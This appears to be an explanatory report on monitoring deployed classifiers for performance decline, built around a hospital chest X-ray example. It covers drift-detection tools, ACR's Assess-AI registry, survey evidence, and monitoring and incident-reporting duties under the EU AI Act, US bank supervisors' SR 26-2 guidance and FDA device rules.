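The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed received varying amounts of help from vendors. One said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to give feedback. Others described ways to send anonymised cases to the vendor. Most thought hospitals and vendors should share the responsibility, and one objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". Two thought hospitals deserved compensation for the data they supply, such as a discount or paid research time. That seems fair as long as the compensation does not depend on the results.

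Coombs and colleagues want hospital policies to require vendors to disclose significant changes. The X-ray hospital could also ask for a version number with every answer, notice before each update, access to the previous version, and a deadline for replying to incident reports. At the costs assumed earlier, reading the two machines' 100 daily images by hand while waiting for a reply costs about 400 units a day, so waiting two weeks instead of one day would cost about 5,200 units more.

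### What monitoring software does

Ordinary software monitoring checks whether a server is running and how fast it responds. Evidently AI, the company behind an open-source monitoring library of the same name, explains in its guide that a classifier needs more than this, because a model that receives corrupted data will usually still return an answer, with no error message. The guide suggests two monitoring loops, one that checks inputs and outputs immediately and one that measures performance when labels arrive.

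| Function | Work in the X-ray service | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Flags the 30 images with unusual brightness | Misses the other 70 altered images |
| Drift test | Compares each machine's recent scores with its earlier ones | Cannot tell whether a changed score is wrong |
| Performance estimate | Estimates the error rate before labels arrive | Misses concept shift |
| Alert | Notifies the operator on duty | Has no effect if nobody has to respond |
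| Dashboard | Breaks failures down by machine and software version | Covers only what the log contains |
| Version registry | Lists the classifier version and threshold in use on each date | Omits updates that the provider does not announce |

The Evidently library is written in Python, and the company also sells a cloud service built on it. The guide recommends comparing current data with a stable past period long enough to include seasonal changes. Alerts can trigger actions such as switching to an earlier model version. The guide rightly calls drift detection a heuristic, but it also says performance should be reasonably consistent if the main input variables remain stable. This expectation fails under concept shift, as in the healed-scar example.

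Other Python libraries are more specialised. NannyML is best known for estimating performance without labels, so its estimates depend on the assumptions described earlier. Alibi Detect offers tests for drift and unusual inputs, but these tests do not measure errors. River is for models that learn from one case at a time. Its drift detectors can follow a stream of errors, but only if somebody supplies the labels. With any of these libraries, the hospital must still decide how many extra errors to tolerate. Before relying on one, it should check the licence and the date of the latest release. It should also test its alarms again after every upgrade, because a changed default can move an alarm limit.

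According to the Evidently guide, a central data team typically monitors an organisation's data sources, while machine-learning engineers and data scientists monitor the models. A fault can go unnoticed because neither team is responsible for it. In the example, the imaging department was responsible for the contrast setting, and perhaps neither team would have thought to ask that department.

Too many alarms are also a problem. Suppose one engineer looks after 30 classifiers, each with five daily checks that have a 1% chance of a false alarm. The engineer gets about 45 false alarms in 30 days. If one real fault also sets off an alarm, only one alarm in 46 is real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% per check would reduce the false alarms to four or five, though small faults would take longer to detect. Grouping alarms with the same cause also helps, so that one faulty scanner creates one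 case instead of 20.

An alarm may correctly detect a change that needs no repair. In a summary of earlier research on how engineers work, Leest and colleagues write that teams follow drift and data-quality measures on dashboards and investigate alerts on call, although these measures are only weakly related to actual performance loss. Engineers may well begin to ignore such alerts. A hospital can check for this by recording the response time for each alarm and how often alarms lead to repairs.

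### Assess-AI, a registry shared by hospitals

A hospital that monitors a classifier without data from other sites may not be able to tell a local fault from a fault in the product. If the error rate rises at every site that uses a new version, the version is the likely cause. If it rises at only one site, staff should first check that site's scanners and patients.

ACR's Assess-AI registry makes such comparisons for imaging AI in the United States. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* and Coombs and colleagues describe how it works:

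1. Software at the hospital collects the AI results, details of the examination, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. The hospital is responsible for removing identifying information, apart from the examination date, and can preview the data before sending it.
2. A large language model reads each report and answers a set question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain.
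3. The registry compares this answer with the imaging AI's result and calculates concordance, the share of cases in which the two agree.
4. Dashboards show the hospital its own trend alongside national figures and those of similar facilities.
5. Staff can open the cases that disagree on a local system, which displays the image, the report and the AI result together.

Because nobody has to label images specially, the registry can cover far more cases than an audit sample could. Staff can also filter the results by scanner and software version, which would have helped in the contrast case. Comparison with other sites can also correct false expectations. Coombs and colleagues note that a disease is often rarer at a hospital than in the data behind a product's regulatory clearance, so a smaller share of its alerts are correct. At the error rates measured in its release test, 92.5% of the X-ray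 classifier's flags are correct if 40% of images are abnormal, but only 67% if 10% are.

High concordance does not prove that a classifier is accurate, however. ACR calls the extracted answers "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that language models can hallucinate and be overconfident. It says it tests its prompts and models and monitors their performance. The AI result may also sway radiologists who see it before writing their reports.

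These two problems can offset each other. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of images and radiologists repeat a third of its mistakes in their reports. The reports then differ from the classifier's results on 4% of images. If the language model misreads 2% of reports at random, the registry measures a disagreement rate of 0.04 × 0.98 + 0.96 × 0.02, or 5.8%, which is close to the true error rate. If the classifier's error rate doubles to 12%, the measured rate rises only to 9.7%, so the registry shows a much smaller decline in performance than the real one. A hospital in Assess-AI should therefore have radiologists label a small random sample without seeing the AI result, and use it to correct the registry's figures.

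The registry also covers only certain tasks. ACR (2026) names twelve, including brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung, fluid around the lung and breast density. None is a general sorting of chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, so the X-ray hospital might be able to monitor only some of the findings that matter to it. Participation fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging locations, and organisations new to ACR's registries also pay a one-time registration fee of $500.

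Other registries have a narrower purpose. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists runs one that lists products and where they are used, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Chow and colleagues report that it did not collect performance data when they wrote. Such a list can help a hospital find others using the same classifier, but it cannot show whether the classifier is getting worse.

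### How organisations monitor in practice

US hospitals report checking their machine learning models more than they used to. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* analyses a national survey of hospitals. Among those that use machine learning in their record systems, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that did so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of these hospitals evaluated or monitored their models after deployment.

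These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models well enough to support a strong assurance claim. Hospitals reported on themselves, and a yes could mean anything from a daily sequential test to one meeting a year. The survey also concerned models in record systems, which often come from the record system's supplier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025, and 73% of those got it entirely from sources other than their record system's supplier. Monitoring tools that come with the record system may therefore not cover imaging AI.

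Chow and colleagues' interviews give a less reassuring picture of radiology. In spring 2024 they interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still being evaluated. The most common method was to compare AI results with radiology reports by hand. Only one interviewee described using language software to read the reports, and statistical monitoring was rare. Lack of time was the most frequent complaint, and one radiologist had done the work unpaid. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

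The interviewees were a small group chosen for their experience of or interest in AI, so the share who monitor may well be lower among radiologists in general. But some of the projects under evaluation in 2024 will have gone live since, perhaps with monitoring. The interviews are more useful for explaining why simple schemes fail. Some departments gave radiologists a button to agree or disagree with each AI result. Interviewees said that some colleagues never clicked it, and that those who did tended to click on errors and not on normal cases. An error rate calculated from these clicks would be meaningless.

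Rao and colleagues found similar worries in other industries. Their March 2026 report draws on workshops attended by federal staff and about 200 outside experts. They sorted the workshop remarks and the literature into six kinds of monitoring: whether a system works, whether its service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. How people interact with AI took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which suggests that researchers may be neglecting something practitioners find difficult. Participants also mentioned the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the lack of trusted standards.

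The report lists problems but cannot show how common each one is. NIST also relied on notes instead of recordings. The report's remark on alert fatigue is about users who ignore pop-up requests for feedback, so it is not evidence about engineers who receive drift alarms.

### Does monitoring improve outcomes?

The hospital surveys, the interviews and the NIST report do not compare patients' outcomes with and without monitoring. Chow and colleagues cite a scoping review of performance monitoring for clinical AI in which opinion papers, narrative reviews and simulations outnumbered clinical trials and studies of real-world use. Nirujan and colleagues found the same imbalance beyond healthcare. Many of the 44 studies they reviewed proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic operation. The systems rarely connected alarms, version records and human decisions in one process.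 The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on evidence that classifiers fail after release and that tests can detect some of the failures, not on measured benefits to patients.

A trial of monitoring would be difficult because serious failures are rare. Suppose 40 hospitals took part, half of them with monitoring, and one hospital in five had a harmful failure each year. Each group would have about four failures a year, too few to compare patients' outcomes reliably. A cheaper study could feed known faults to silent copies of the classifier at each hospital and measure how long staff took to find the cause and decide what to do. That would test the people and records as well as the software, but it would not show whether faster repairs make patients healthier.

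## Duties under law and supervisory guidance

Whether an organisation has a legal duty to monitor its classifier depends on the classifier's purpose and the country. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, US bank supervisors' SR 26-2 guidance, and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for medical devices.

| Question | EU AI Act | SR 26-2 | FDA device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
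| Which classifiers? | "High-risk" ones, such as those for credit scoring or in medical devices | Banks' statistical and AI models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | Those that count as medical devices |
| Who monitors? | The provider, with help from deployers | The bank, even if it bought the model | Mainly the manufacturer |
| What must they collect? | Relevant performance data throughout the system's life | Evidence that the model still performs as expected, including real outcomes | Complaints and reports of harm or malfunction |
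| What triggers action? | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | The bank's own performance limits | A death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction |
| Does it bind? | Yes, but the main duties start in December 2027 or later | No | Yes for incident reports, no for advice on tracking performance |

None of the three specifies a general maximum error rate or a minimum number of labels, so an organisation with a duty to monitor still has to choose its own metric, tolerance and sample size.

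### Article 72 of the AI Act

A classifier can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, including credit. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices. A classifier that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The chest X-ray classifier would normally belong to the second group, and a spam filter to neither. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made at the time of the original proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

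Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. That wording seems to rule out simply waiting for complaints. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interactions with other AI systems, for example if the X-ray classifier's scores feed another program that orders the radiologists' worklist.

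Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to monitor a high-risk classifier after deployment, but the hospital using it has the patients and the true labels. Under the article, deployers "may" provide data but are not required to, so a provider that wants regular audit results should secure them by contract.

The monitoring system must follow a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, removed the Commission's power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers must still have a plan, but they can choose its format. The European Commission described the change as removing "the prescription of a harmonised post-market monitoring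 plan", which could be misread as making the plan itself optional.

It is slightly unclear whether medical device manufacturers may use their own format for the monitoring plan. The amending regulation's preamble calls the template voluntary, but Article 72 lets these manufacturers add the AI Act's requirements to a monitoring plan they already have under device law, "using the template". Manufacturers that prefer their own format will need the guidance to settle the question.

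### Duties of deployers

*Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law.

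Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. In the earlier case of the changed contrast setting, the hospital would have had such a reason by Tuesday afternoon, when radiologists found 21 abnormal X-rays marked as normal. But the lead radiologist withdrew the classifier only from the two affected machines, and it is unclear whether a partial suspension satisfies Article 26. The duty to suspend might not arise if the provider's instructions excluded the new contrast setting, even though the patients would be in the same danger.

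Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. Six months is too short for the X-ray service, where a missed tumour may cause no symptoms for two years. The hospital should keep its logs for longer if data protection law allows.

The 2026 amendment makes it easier for deployers to monitor their systems for bias. Such monitoring can require sensitive personal data, for example to compare error rates between ethnic groups. The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using this data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that basis to deployers but does not require them to look for bias. Deployers may use sensitive data only if no other data would do, must restrict access to it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

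### Reporting serious incidents

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
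- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, reduced to ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. Suppose a classifier that ranks emergency calls gives a call low priority and the caller dies. If the emergency service learns of this on 1 March, the report is due by 11 March, though the provider may send an incomplete report first.

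The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider that wants to return to an older version immediately should therefore keep an exact copy of the faulty one and inform the authorities first.

For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules for deaths and injuries. If the X-ray classifier missed a collapsed lung and the patient died, the manufacturer would report under device law. Article 73 might also apply if the classifier missed far more abnormalities in one ethnic group.

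Incident reports are a poor way to find a gradual decline in accuracy. If the X-ray classifier's error rate rose from 6% to 10%, it would make 40 more errors a day, but each would look like an ordinary missed finding or false alarm, and only an audit would reveal the increase.

### When the EU duties apply

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left it unchanged. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the technical requirements and the deployer duties. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which has led to two readings of when they apply.

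| Duty | Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | Annex I products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer duties (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73), literal reading | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reports, later reading | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* follows the literal reading for Annex I products, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives August 2026 as the date for incident reports. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for incident reports and the related provider duties in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

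Under the literal reading, providers would have to check compliance with technical requirements that do not yet apply, for systems that the Act's classification rules do not yet cover. For Annex I products, the monitoring duty would also start a year before the original date of August 2027, even though the amendment was meant to give providers more time.

Article 111 also supports the later reading. As amended, it applies the Act to a high-risk system already on the market before the postponed rules start only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Every high-risk system in use today predates the start of those rules, so Articles 72 and 73 seem to bind almost nobody yet, whatever their own starting date. The later dates are therefore probably right in practice, though only the EU's courts can settle the point. A provider that starts monitoring now does not need to know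 which date is right.

The same article could leave many classifiers outside the Act for years. If the X-ray provider sold its first copy before August 2028, it could keep selling the same design without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities, possibly including public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. Because a significant change would make the whole Act apply, a provider whose classifier has deteriorated might put off a redesign.

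### SR 26-2 and US banks

In April 2026, three US bank supervisors (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued new guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, including AI classifiers for credit or fraud. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. It also excludes generative AI and "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the supervisors consider both novel and rapidly evolving. A bank that replaced its fraud classifier with a large language model would therefore have to design its own controls.

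The supervisors expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if they rely heavily on complex models or have unusual activities. The effort a bank puts into a model should depend on the model's inherent risk, its purpose and the size of the business it affects. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may be enough to monitor its performance and any conditions that could make it material.

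The guidance describes two activities that together resemble the monitoring plan in the X-ray example. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether a model still performs as expected after changes in products, clients, data or markets. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened. If errors are material or stay outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. It may also apply an "overlay", a correction to the model's output, such as adding a percentage point to every predicted default rate.

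Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loans and its model predicts that 400 of the borrowers (4%) will default within a year, but 470 do. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance alone would rarely add more than about 40 defaults, so the model has probably underestimated the risk. The bank would have to consider a correction if its limit were 10% above the prediction (440 defaults), but could carry on if its limit were 25% above (500). Either course would be consistent with the guidance. The comparison excludes rejected applicants, because nobody sees whether they would have defaulted.

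Banks often buy models whose suppliers keep the code, training data or methods secret. The supervisors acknowledge this but say the same principles apply. The bank should try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor the model and analyse its outcomes. The supervisors also accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. Much of the evidence about an opaque classifier therefore has to come from its results. The guidance contains no remedy if the supplier also withholds details of the development data, so the bank has to negotiate access or limit its use of the model.

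People who review a model should have the expertise to criticise it, the independence to stay objective and the standing to get changes made. The supervisors call this "effective challenge". The independent reviewer in the X-ray hospital has a similar role.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance. Under a footnote in SR 26-2, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor model risk management. A bank would therefore not be criticized merely for lacking a monitoring plan, but supervisors could act if an unmonitored credit model led to reckless lending. SR 26-2 also sets no fixed interval for checking models, whereas the older SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year.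 The OCC said in April that the supervisors planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic AI that the guidance leaves out.

### What the FDA requires after clearance

Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States must investigate complaints. They generally have 30 days to report to the FDA after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and such injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The FDA can order manufacturers to study certain higher-risk devices after release.

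These general rules do not require anyone to measure a classifier's current error rate, so they share the weakness of Article 73. A predetermined change control plan can set performance limits for updates, but it is optional and does not by itself ensure that anyone audits an unchanged version.

The FDA's *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for comment issued in September 2025, acknowledges that many AI devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The agency asked which metrics and data sources people use, how they combine human review with automated checks, what triggers a closer evaluation, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical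 use. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The request is neither draft nor final guidance and creates no duties, but its questions suggest that the FDA had not yet settled on a standard definition of unacceptable decline.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life cycle, including how manufacturers might monitor performance after release. The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes a gradual move from an early idea of a special route for adaptive algorithms to detailed recommendations covering a device's whole life cycle. The guidance was still a draft when the FDA later requested public comment, so manufacturers should check the FDA's current list before relying on it. Even a final version would contain recommendations rather than binding rules.

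### Flexible duties or fixed limits

The European Union dropped the binding template mainly because it wanted to harmonise such conditions only where strictly necessary. It added that providers would also benefit from being able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The US bank supervisors similarly argue that a practice may work at one bank but be ineffective at another. If a law set a fixed metric, such as requiring 90% of flags to be correct, it could allow the X-ray classifier at a hospital where 40% of the images are abnormal but ban it at one where only 10% are, although the classifier worked equally well on each class of image at both. Fixed metrics also need agreed standards, and participants in the NIST workshops complained that trusted ones were lacking.

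Flexible duties are hard to enforce, and they let an organisation choose monitoring that will rarely find anything. Suppose two providers each promise an error rate of at most 8%, accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and have classifiers whose error rate has risen to 10%. One labels 100 images a month and has about a 12% chance of detecting the rise that month, while the other labels 1,500 and has about an 86% chance. An inspector who checked only for a documented monitoring system would find one at both providers. The provider that labels fewer images also spends less and has fewer alarms to explain.

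Regulators could specify what a monitoring plan must disclose and leave the numbers to the provider. The Commission's template could ask for the claim, the tolerance, the smallest rise that the monitoring can reliably detect, the expected delay, the false-alarm rate, and the time allowed for a response. An authority could reject a plan as too weak for a high-risk use, and a hospital could compare plans before buying. Fixed limits make more sense where circumstances vary less, as with deadlines for incident reports. They also make more sense for a single well-defined task such as breast screening, once regulators have agreed how to obtain the true labels.
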